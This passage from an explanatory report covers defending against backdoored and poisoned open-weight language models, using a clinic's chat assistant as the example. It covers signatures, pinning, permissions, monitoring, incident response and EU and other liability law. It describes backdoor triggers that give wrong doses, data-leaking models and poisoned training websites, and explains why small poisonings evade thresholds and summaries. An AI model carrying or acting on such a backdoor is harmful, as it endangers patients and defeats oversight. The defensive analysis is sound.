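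A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key published the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves well. A fine-tuner can sign a model they have deliberately backdoored, or one whose data were poisoned without their knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven partner agencies released in March 2026, warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. The account behind the malicious template update of November 2026 could have given that update a valid signature.

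The clinic also has to know whose signature to expect. The repository that imitated an OpenAI release could have carried a valid signature in the impostor's name. Verifying that signature would have protected only users who also checked whether the signer was OpenAI.

A signature, like a hash, no longer matches once someone fine-tunes or compresses the model. The volunteer could sign his compressed file, but the signature would only identify him as its publisher. NCSC-NZ suggests "reproducible builds", in which a publisher releases the components and instructions so that users can make the final file themselves and compare hashes. If the fine-tuner did this for a compressed version of its model, the clinic would not have to trust the volunteer. Fogel and colleagues note that ordinary software has standards for recording how each file was built, but open-weight models have no equivalent guarantee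 for their templates.

Some hubs have adopted signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that its signing format is built into NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle, and NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in NGC. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of how many public models are signed or how many operators check the signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with three sites that distribute other kinds of software and found that publishers sign far more often when a site requires it.

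### Lists of components

An AI bill of materials lists the parts of an AI system. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a minimum set of entries, including the model's producer, version and hash, the model it was fine-tuned from, and the origin of its datasets. From such a list, the clinic could learn which developer's model the medical firm's product is built on, which may not be clear from the weights alone. If a researcher later found a fault in that original model, the clinic could use the list to check whether it was affected.

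The supplier writes the list, so the clinic still depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. The G7 entries are voluntary, and an author who lacks the model file may enter its hash as "unknown". There is also no separate entry for a chat template. The working group acknowledges that a list alone is not enough and recommends connecting it to tools and bulletins that report known weaknesses. This would help with known faults, but no bulletin would include an undiscovered backdoor.

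Even so, asking for a list takes the clinic almost no effort. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) advises organisations that buy or run software, including AI software, to request such a list. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA and other partners, goes further and recommends that buyers consider requiring a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. A developer who had never looked for poison could truthfully sign such a certificate, because it covers only compromised data that is known.

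### Fixed versions

The clinic should pin its model by recording the exact version and hash, keeping its own copy, and loading nothing else. NCSC-NZ recommends that organisations keep a register of the model versions they have tested and approved, and test each new version before approving it. Pinning an inspected version would have kept out the November update.

A pinned file keeps any backdoor it already contains. Pinning also delays improvements, such as a corrected template, until someone has time to test them. The clinic should therefore pin the model but keep installing security updates for the program that runs it.

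### Limits on what the assistant can do

The assistant's tools determine which actions a compromised model can take. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance's examples of excessive access include a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings instead of only the requester's.

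The clinic's assistant needs only to see free times and change the current patient's appointments. The booking program should enforce that limit by taking the patient's identity from her login and rejecting requests about anyone else. An instruction in the system prompt is a poor substitute because a compromised model may ignore it, as the one in JFrog's experiment did. With the limit in the booking program, a backdoor could still cancel the appointments of patients who triggered it, but not the whole month's appointments.

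The booking program should also check every request. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer-service agent's permissions are checked only at startup. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the agent to reach customers' accounts, and then moves on to billing and refunds because the systems are poorly separated.

ASD's ACSC tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. By that standard, the assistant shouldn't have access to patients' records. Without them it would be less useful, because it couldn't tell a patient which test her doctor had ordered, but it also couldn't leak them.

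Patients will still type private details into the chat, so the clinic also needs to restrict the model's network access. A firewall should let the computer that runs the model reach only the leaflet store and the booking program. This rule would have stopped the data-leaking models described earlier. Data could still leave through a permitted connection, so the clinic should limit what the assistant can send to each program.

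A blocked connection is also a useful warning. The assistant has no good reason to contact an unknown server, so one attempt would justify an investigation, whereas strange wording in an answer usually has an innocent explanation.

Human confirmation suits actions that are hard to undo. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the guidance calls for approval where "the cost of error is high", such as when an agent deletes critical records or sends data out of the network. At the clinic, the patient could confirm a cancellation herself. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message based on the request the booking program received, because a compromised model might misdescribe the request. Staff should approve anything that affects more than one patient.

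### Why permissions do not stop false advice

A compromised model could injure someone even if it is perfectly confined. A clinic's assistant must have permission to answer patients, and a firewall can't detect that "take two tablets" should have been "take one tablet." The harm occurs when the patient acts on the advice at home, where the clinic has no control.

Operators can limit what the assistant is able to write. When a patient asks about a dose, for example, the model could choose a leaflet and the website could show the pharmacist's approved text unchanged. A compromised model might still choose the wrong leaflet, such as the one for adults when the patient is a child, but it couldn't invent a dose. The patient would lose the tailored explanation that makes a chat model attractive.

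Another remedy is to let the model write freely and have a separate program compare every dose with a list the pharmacist maintains. The medical knowledge-graph check described earlier works similarly. A dose list would miss other dangerous advice, such as telling a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday. It could also pass a dose that is normally safe but too high for someone with kidney disease.

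A second chat model could look for a wider range of errors. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that poisoning one may not affect the majority. The models must differ in origin, not only in name. NCSC-NZ accepts that such methods need more resources and may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

Having a pharmacist read the advice before the patient sees it offers the best protection, but it takes a lot of time. Suppose the assistant has 300 conversations a day, and 60 of them mention a dose. At two minutes each, checking those 60 would take two hours a day. If the software passed every answer whose dose matched an approved list and sent the other 10% to the pharmacist, the work would fall to 12 minutes. But the pharmacist would no longer see the answers that passed, including any with errors the list doesn't cover.

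Review also delays answers, and a patient who has just taken too many tablets can't wait. The website should immediately show her an emergency number in text that the model can't change.

### Logs and monitoring

A clinic that rents a model may be able to consult the provider's usage logs. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers' logs do not carry over to models that people run locally, so a clinic that runs its own model has to keep its own logs. These should contain the whole conversation, the system prompt, the retrieved leaflets, the model's version and every request to a tool. The booking program and the firewall should keep separate logs, since a compromised model's text may not show what it did.

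The assistant should not be able to alter any of these records. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

Automatic monitoring works best when a fault is common. NSA suggests that a slow decline in performance probably comes from changing data, while an abrupt change more likely indicates an attack. An update that spoiled every answer would cause such an abrupt change. But if one conversation in 10,000 contained a backdoor's trigger, the clinic would have about one triggered conversation every 33 days, too few to affect any average. The clinic would then depend more on people noticing bad answers, so patients and local pharmacists need an easy way to report them.

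The clinic's logs would be small, although ASD's ACSC warns that agents can produce very large ones. If each of 300 daily conversations had five turns, and the model read 5,000 tokens per turn at about four bytes each, a full record would take 30 megabytes a day, or 11 gigabytes a year, which an ordinary laptop could store.

The risk to privacy is a bigger drawback. The logs would contain symptoms, medicines and perhaps things that patients have told nobody else, so they would be a tempting target for thieves. Deleting them after 90 days would reduce this risk, but if the clinic discovered a backdoor after six months of steady use, it would already have deleted about half of the affected conversations. The clinic could instead delete the text after 90 days but keep a list of who used which model version and when. It could then warn all the affected patients, though it couldn't tell those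 whose conversations had been deleted whether the advice they received was wrong.

### When something goes wrong

Suppose a pharmacist calls to report that the assistant told a patient to take twice the correct dose. The clinic should withdraw the assistant without waiting to learn the cause, and show patients the approved leaflets and a phone number instead. It should also revoke the assistant's access to the booking program. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* warns that an agent that is not properly shut down can retain access and continue to act.

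Before replacing anything, staff should copy the model file, template, settings and logs, because investigators will need the exact version and the hub may soon remove its own copy. They should also replay the suspicious conversation several times, because an agent can act differently on identical prompts, as ASD's ACSC notes. If a backdoor works one time in five, there is an 80% chance that it won't appear in a single replay, but only about a 1% chance that it won't appear in any of 20.

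The clinic can then consider rolling back to an earlier version. Official guidance refers to restoring a "known-good" version or the last known safe state. That suits a malicious update, provided the clinic kept the version it had approved. If the backdoor was in the weights from the beginning, every saved version may contain it, and the clinic will need a model from a different source. The investigators should therefore find out when the fault first appeared before anyone puts an old version back into service.

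Tracing the affected patients could take much longer than withdrawing the model. If the faulty version had been in service for 60 days, there would be 18,000 conversations to check, and about 3,600 of them would mention a dose. Comparing these with the approved list might leave 360 for the pharmacist to review, which would take 30 hours at five minutes each.

Patients shouldn't have to wait for that work to finish. The clinic could immediately tell everyone who asked about a dose to check it with a pharmacist, and later contact those who received wrong advice. A useful notice lists the dates and medicines concerned and explains what to do. The clinic should also warn the supplier and the hub, since other operators may be running the same file, and it may have a legal duty to report the incident.

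NCSC-NZ recommends preparing a response plan for the AI supply chain, and ASD's ACSC adds that organisations should test theirs. A small clinic could run a simple test by switching the assistant off on a quiet afternoon and checking that patients can still reach someone.

### What a small clinic can afford

The measures differ in which failures they address.

| Measure | False dosage advice | Leaked records | Malicious update |
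|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | No help if the publisher's own model is faulty | No help if the publisher's own model is faulty | Rejects an impostor's file, but accepts a bad one from the real publisher |
| Pinned version | No effect on a fault already in the file | No effect on a fault already in the file | Keeps the update out until the clinic approves it |
| Tool permissions | No effect | Keep records away from the model, but not what patients type | Limit the actions of the updated model |
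| Network limits | No effect | Block transfers to unknown servers | Can block automatic downloads |
| Human confirmation | Helps if a pharmacist reads the advice | Can stop an unusual transfer | Lets staff test the new version first |
| Independent dose check | Catches doses that differ from the approved list | No effect | Catches only wrong doses |
| Logs | Show who received the advice | Can show what left, and when | Show who used the new version |
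| Rollback | Helps only if an earlier version is clean | Can stop further leaks, but can't recover the data | Restores the approved version |

The measures that deal with leaks and updates take the least work. A technician could probably pin the model, block outgoing connections and restrict the booking program in a few days, and these limits would then need little attention. Protecting against false advice takes more work because a pharmacist has to spend time on it for as long as the assistant is in service.

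A clinic that can't spare that time should not let the model write answers about doses. It could still use the model for questions about opening hours and directions, and show approved leaflets for all medical questions. ASD's ACSC also advises organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives to agents. An ordinary booking form and a searchable page of leaflets would provide much of what the assistant does without a language model.

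## Legal duties and liability

Suppose a clinic's chat assistant tells a patient to take twice the correct dose, the overdose injures her, and an investigator traces the error to a backdoor in the downloaded model. Regulators can examine whether each company in the supply chain met its safety duties and fine those that did not. Separate liability rules determine whether the patient gets compensation. In the EU, the main texts are the AI Act for safety duties and the new Product Liability Directive for compensation. The AI Act's rule on data poisoning does not apply yet, and the new directive covers only products marketed or first used after 9 December 2026.

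### The AI Act's rule on poisoning

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the finished product built around a model. The strictest duties for systems fall on the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the organisation that develops it and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties.

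Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. A system covered by one of these laws can be high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment.

Article 15 explicitly mentions data poisoning. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data or pre-trained components (European Commission, *Article 15*, online copy). The reference to pre-trained components matters most to the clinic, which downloaded its model from strangers.

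The rule sets no threshold for compliance. No test can prove that a model has no backdoor, so regulators would probably judge the precautions the provider took. Technical standards should eventually define which precautions are enough, but they are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, the security rule for the most powerful general-purpose models.

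The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The postponement covers Article 15 and Article 25, which divides responsibility among the companies in a supply chain. The Omnibus also lets a product that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements.

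Some systems will stay exempt after those dates. If a provider lawfully markets one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells its first medical assistant in July 2028 could sell the same one for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing a compromised model with a different one might count as a significant change, so a company that repairs the fault this way could lose its exemption.

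The clinic's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only books appointments and shows approved leaflets. If the clinic intends it to recommend doses to individual patients, it is probably a medical device, and EU law requires an outside assessment for most such software. The National Law Review lists medical devices among the products covered by the later deadline. The Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

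The clinic must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus removed any requirement to guarantee a particular level. If the assistant leaks patients' data, EU data protection law generally gives the clinic 72 hours from learning of the leak to notify the authorities. The clinic must also tell the patients if the risk to them is high. If the assistant is a medical device, the medical device rules already apply, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

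### When the clinic becomes the provider

The clinic may be responsible as a provider even if it did not make the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Omnibus changes, another organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

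A company can become a provider by changing what a system is used for, even if it leaves the model untouched. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects a general chat system to a tool for ranking job applicants. The law firm Freshfields likewise notes that an organisation can take on a provider's duties by using a chatbot for a high-risk purpose. From August 2028, the clinic could therefore have to meet Article 15 for a model whose training data it has never seen.

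The boundary between user and provider is unclear when staff use a general assistant for many tasks. Schnurr asks whether an employer becomes a provider if its personnel department uses a chatbot to summarise applications but ranks the candidates by hand. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that published his paper, though the views are his own.

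Updates raise a similar difficulty. Schnurr describes a supplier that replaces the model inside a high-risk system with a newer version. This may count as a substantial modification, depending partly on whether the original safety assessment anticipated it. The assessment is very unlikely to have anticipated a malicious update, but the clinic might not know that one had occurred.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when several systems use one another's outputs. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's surgical risk, and two others use that estimate to adjust anaesthesia advice and ward alarms. A routine update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. A backdoor that altered the risk estimate could do harm in the same way, and the alarm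 supplier might get the blame.

Under the amended Article 25, the original provider of a system must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. That would be useful to the clinic, but the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

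A supplier of only a model must instead make a written agreement with the provider of the high-risk system about the information, access and help it will give. Free open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The clinic's medical model might be exempt if fine-tuning has made it too specialized to count as general-purpose. Either way, the clinic can't make an agreement with an anonymous account.

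The Omnibus lets authorities fine companies that break these rules on cooperation. *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, Eduverse's online copy of the consolidated law, lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by operators. The lower figure applies to small companies, so a clinic with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000.

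### Why most fine-tuners escape the rules for models

The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, these providers must document how they trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open licence doesn't have to provide the documentation or the information for companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models.

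The clinic would therefore receive the least documentation from the kind of supplier it depends on most. The supplier must still publish a summary of the training content, but a list of major sources would not reveal a few hundred poisoned pages. A supplier can lose the exemption by charging for the model. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that charging includes requiring a paid licence for commercial use, and collecting personal data in exchange for access unless the data are used only for security.

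Providers of systemic-risk models have further duties, whether or not the model is open. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists these as assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents without undue delay, and protecting the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory part of the Act, suggests securing weights, servers and datasets. It mentions theft, leaks and unauthorised access but not poisoning. Protecting a company's own servers also does not stop its crawler from collecting poisoned data from public websites.

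A fine-tuner takes on these duties only if it becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when this happens. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, it depends on whether the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes that it does if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

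A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

computing ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose the clinic's original model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold would be a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. If the medical firm fine-tuned the model three times over on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, it used 150 million tokens and about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The firm would have to do more than 30,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

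If the fine-tuner doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model needed, Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* gives substitute thresholds of one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one-third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The medical firm would still be below the lower threshold by a factor of about 4,600.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This sensibly spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but the amount of computing used is a poor measure of the danger from a backdoor. A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to plant one, and training on them uses far less than the threshold of one-third of the original computing. Because that threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, a regulator could argue that a harmful backdoor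 changes a model's capabilities significantly however little computing it took, though a court might not agree.

Even a fine-tuner that passed the threshold would have duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It would have to document its own medical data, for example, but not the web pages that the developer used.

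The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Providers of models marketed before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office supervises certain systems built by the same group of companies as their underlying model. The clinic built its assistant on someone else's model, so it would deal with a national authority. The patient could complain to that authority, but any fine would go to the public budget, so she would have to seek compensation separately.

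### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI software that people use over the internet. An organisation that develops a product for its own use can be a manufacturer, so a clinic that builds an assistant around a downloaded model could be one.

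The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the clinic launched its assistant in November 2026, the patient would have to rely on national law based on the old rules, and lawyers disagree about whether those rules treat software alone as a product. If the clinic substantially modified the assistant in January 2027, for instance by giving it a new model, the new rules might apply.

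EU countries also had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself let a patient sue a private company. If her country is late, its courts should interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law. She might have a claim against the state for the delay, but that claim would be slower and less certain.

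A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so a supplier's failure to protect a model from tampering can help to show a defect. An outsider's attack, such as poisoning the developer's web data, doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to an injured patient, even if the attack contributed to the harm.

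The patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. The directive makes this easier. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect if the defendant refuses, or if she shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can then try to rebut the presumption.

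These rules suit compromised models well, because the patient can't inspect billions of weights. She doesn't need to prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A conversation log showing a dangerously wrong dose would be useful evidence of a defect, whether the cause was poisoning or an unintentional error. The postponement of Article 15 makes her task harder, because she can't cite a breach of it until August 2028.

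The biggest legal uncertainty is whether wrong advice counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, rather than minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The new directive also excludes information as such.

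A clinic could argue that its assistant's advice is also information. The patient could reply that a newspaper only prints a columnist's words, whereas the assistant's software malfunctioned and produced the wrong dose. Her argument seems stronger, especially if the clinic offered the assistant as a tool for personal dosing. But the horseradish case involved a similar error, and the courts have not yet settled the question under the new directive.

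The clinic might also argue that the defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer can avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not enough to discover the defect, though a country may restrict this defence. The defence suits backdoors unusually well, but it should weaken as detection improves. For example, if the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues could have reconstructed the trigger, the clinic would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the backdoor.

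The directive does not cover free open-source software that its maker develops or supplies outside commercial activity. This exemption protects a hobbyist who shares a model, but not a company that builds the hobbyist's model into a commercial product. It is less clear whether a large company acts commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services.

The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not loss of privacy, so patients could not claim under it for leaked medical records alone. They could instead seek compensation under data protection law. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the clinic would have to recover its own losses under a contract or other national law.

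### Britain, the United States and Canada

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, whose 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. The code treats data poisoning as a risk specific to AI and expects organisations that use poorly documented models to justify the choice. The European standards organisation ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code and later published a European standard, EN 304 223.

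No authority can fine a British clinic simply for ignoring the code, but a court could consider the code when deciding whether the clinic was negligent. A patient suing over a defective product would rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical object.

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks, published by NIST, is voluntary guidance. A patient suing for negligence would generally have to prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The taxonomy could help her show that poisoning was a known risk. It would help less in showing what a small clinic should have done, because it also describes how limited the available defences are.

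Consumer law may offer another route. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a supplier that advertised a model as "tested for backdoors" without testing it would risk FTC action. American courts are also considering whether chatbots are products. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in a chatbot app rather than ideas expressed in its conversations. This early ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

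Operators might try the defence that Air Canada raised in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case. A passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could claim the reduction after travelling, which contradicted the policy on another page of the airline's website. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and, as the tribunal understood it, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

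British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and nobody suggested that the chatbot was compromised, but the reasoning would make it hard for the clinic to blame "the AI" for a wrong dose.

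The clinic would have a better argument than Air Canada if it had tested the assistant carefully without finding the backdoor, because negligence depends on what a reasonable organisation would have done. Records of version checks and tests would support that argument, but they would be less useful against a strict product liability claim in the EU, where careful conduct alone is no defence.

### Who answers to the clinic's patient

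Suppose the clinic is in the EU, launched its assistant after 9 December 2026, and intended it to give advice about doses. The "medical firm" that fine-tuned the model turns out to be an account name with no company behind it.

| Party | Position under the AI Act | Could the patient claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has duties for general-purpose models, reduced if the model is free and open | Possibly, if it released the model commercially and the original weights were defective |
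| Anonymous fine-tuner | Almost certainly not the provider of a new model | Yes in principle if it planted the backdoor, but she would have to find it |
| Volunteer who compressed the model | Almost certainly not the provider of a new model | Probably not, unless he tampered with the file or was careless |
| Hub | Probably not the provider of the models that users upload | Probably not, unless it knew of the problem and left the file online |
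| Clinic | Probably the provider of a high-risk system from August 2028, unless the grace period applies | Yes, under product liability or for negligent care |

The clinic is the obvious defendant because it chose the model, presented the assistant as its own, can be located, and may have insurance. The patient would need a record of the conversation, medical records showing an overdose, and an expert to link the overdose to her injury. The clinic might argue that she misread the answer or ignored the correct dose on the package, and a court could reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault.

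If the clinic has deleted the conversation, the user may have only her memory of it. A screenshot would help her a great deal. A court can penalise a defendant for withholding evidence, but it is less clear what it would do if the clinic deleted the log months earlier under an ordinary privacy policy.

If the clinic pays her and then tries to recover the money, its case is harder to prove because it must show which supplier introduced the fault. An expert could compare the fine-tuned weights with the developer's originals and test whether the trigger works on both. If it works only on the fine-tuned version, the developer is probably not to blame. If the volunteer published only a compressed file and the fine-tuner has deleted its version, the expert may be unable to tell which of them added the backdoor.

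Even when liability is clear, a claimant may recover no money. The fine-tuner is anonymous, and although the hub may have an email or IP address, it could belong to a stolen account. The licence of a free model also usually disclaims all liability. This can't defeat an injured person's claim under the directive, but it may well defeat the clinic's claim. EU law generally protects companies that host users' files unless they know that the content is illegal and fail to remove it, so a claim against the hub is unlikely to succeed unless somebody had already warned it.

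The directive is meant to ensure that someone in the EU is liable for a product made abroad. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim from an importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and sometimes from a distributor that fails to name its supplier. A model downloaded free from a foreign hub may have no importer or representative. Their absence matters less to a patient of the clinic, who can still sue the clinic, but an uninsured clinic may be unable to pay.

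People who run such models at home have even less protection. Anyone who lost passwords to the malicious Hugging Face models of November 2026 had no clinic or other operator to sue. Those victims will probably bear the loss themselves unless the police identify the people who published the models or someone shows that the hub ignored a warning. Proposals to make hubs trace or check their uploaders are partly meant to address this gap.

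## Who should vet shared models

The clinic's patient can claim compensation only after the wrong dose has hurt her. The hub that hosted the model, the developer that chose its training data, or an outside auditor might have caught the fault earlier. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much checking hubs, developers and auditors should have to do, and about whether people are safer when anyone can download a model's weights.

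### Duties for hubs

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file whenever someone changes a repository. If a file looks unsafe, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. An attacker will ignore that advice, so visitors depend on the warning until the hub disables the repository.

Security companies add their own scans. Protect AI's tool checks several file formats for attacks and draws on reports from people who hunt for flaws, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's tool analyses what the code in a model file would do, because such code is not always malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog.

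Some package registries, where programmers publish code for others to use, require more of publishers. The Python Package Index has required two-factor login of all publishers since 2024. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every release and proof that publishers control the name they publish under. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists two-factor login and signed changes among its features, but neither would reveal who is behind an anonymous account. Attackers still publish malicious packages on these registries despite the stricter rules.

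Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), argue that hubs should put more resources into moderating models, carefully and in proportion to the risk. One check by the hub can protect everyone who downloads the file. Comparing chat templates with known ones would be a good start. Düzgün's scan in November 2026 covered every public model repository on the site, so the hub could surely make the same comparison at each upload.

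On the other side, Hugging Face, GitHub and four other organisations argued in *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) that people should not take on the Act's duties merely by putting open components in a public repository. Identity checks could also drive away honest volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

A hub could reduce that burden by asking for proof of identity only when a model becomes popular. An attacker who inflated a model's download count, as someone apparently did for the fake OpenAI release in May, would then face the check sooner, though he might still pass it with a stolen identity.

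Screening the weights is much harder to justify. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, scanning the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files would produce about 2,260 false alarms. Checking them at an hour each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The scanner would still miss some backdoors. If a hub marked the remaining models as safe, a clinic might also skip its own tests.

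Making a model hub liable for every harmful upload would probably go too far. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, and unlimited liability would give it a strong reason to accept uploads only from large companies. A narrower duty seems better, under which the hub would be liable for harm if it failed to scan for malicious code, compare templates or act on a credible warning, but not if it missed a backdoor that no available scanner could find.

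### Naming the sources of training data

Suppose a researcher discovers that someone bought a medical website's lapsed domain and posted false drug doses there for three months. If developers published their data sources and the dates they copied them, operators could work out which models might have trained on the false pages. Without that information, operators have to ask each developer and trust the answer.

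Developers have competitive reasons to keep their training data sources private. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first filings under a California law, leaving out details that companies consider commercially sensitive. A list of sources could also become evidence in a copyright lawsuit, and it might help an attacker choose which websites to buy or which comment sections to fill with poisoned text.

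The last concern is the weakest because attackers can already study Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use. The other two are real, but they justify limiting who sees the details rather than keeping no record.

The EU requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the required details are too coarse to expose poisoning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what providers must disclose. Its stated aims include protecting copyright and personal data, supporting research and making markets more competitive, and it does not mention poisoning.

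| Where the poison entered | What the summary must contain | What an investigator would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages the developer crawled | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content, and the period of collection | The individual pages and the date of each copy |
| A public dataset | Its name and a link if it is "large", otherwise a general description | The names of smaller datasets |
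| A private dataset from a third party | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Often the name, and always the contents |
| Another model's answers | The name of that model if it is on the market, otherwise a description | The answers themselves |
| Examples written by contractors | A description in words | Who wrote which examples |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images, used in training. If the largest model in the 250-document experiment had trained only on public datasets, the threshold would have been

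0.03 × 260 billion = 7.8 billion tokens.

The poisoned documents held 420,000 tokens, so a dataset of only those documents would have fallen below the threshold, which is more than 18,000 times as large.

The list of domains is more promising. Most websites contribute little text, so a site with 250 long documents might well be in the top 10%. But if the developer crawled 10 million domains, the list would have a million names, and nothing would mark the poisoned one. Poisoned comments posted across other people's websites would be even harder to find, because the list would show only the names of ordinary sites.

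The summary could still help after someone had identified the poison elsewhere, because an investigator who knew the bad website's name could look for it on each developer's list. The provider must also name in the summary any model it modified and any marketed model whose answers it used for training. An operator could then learn that a product might have inherited another model's faults.

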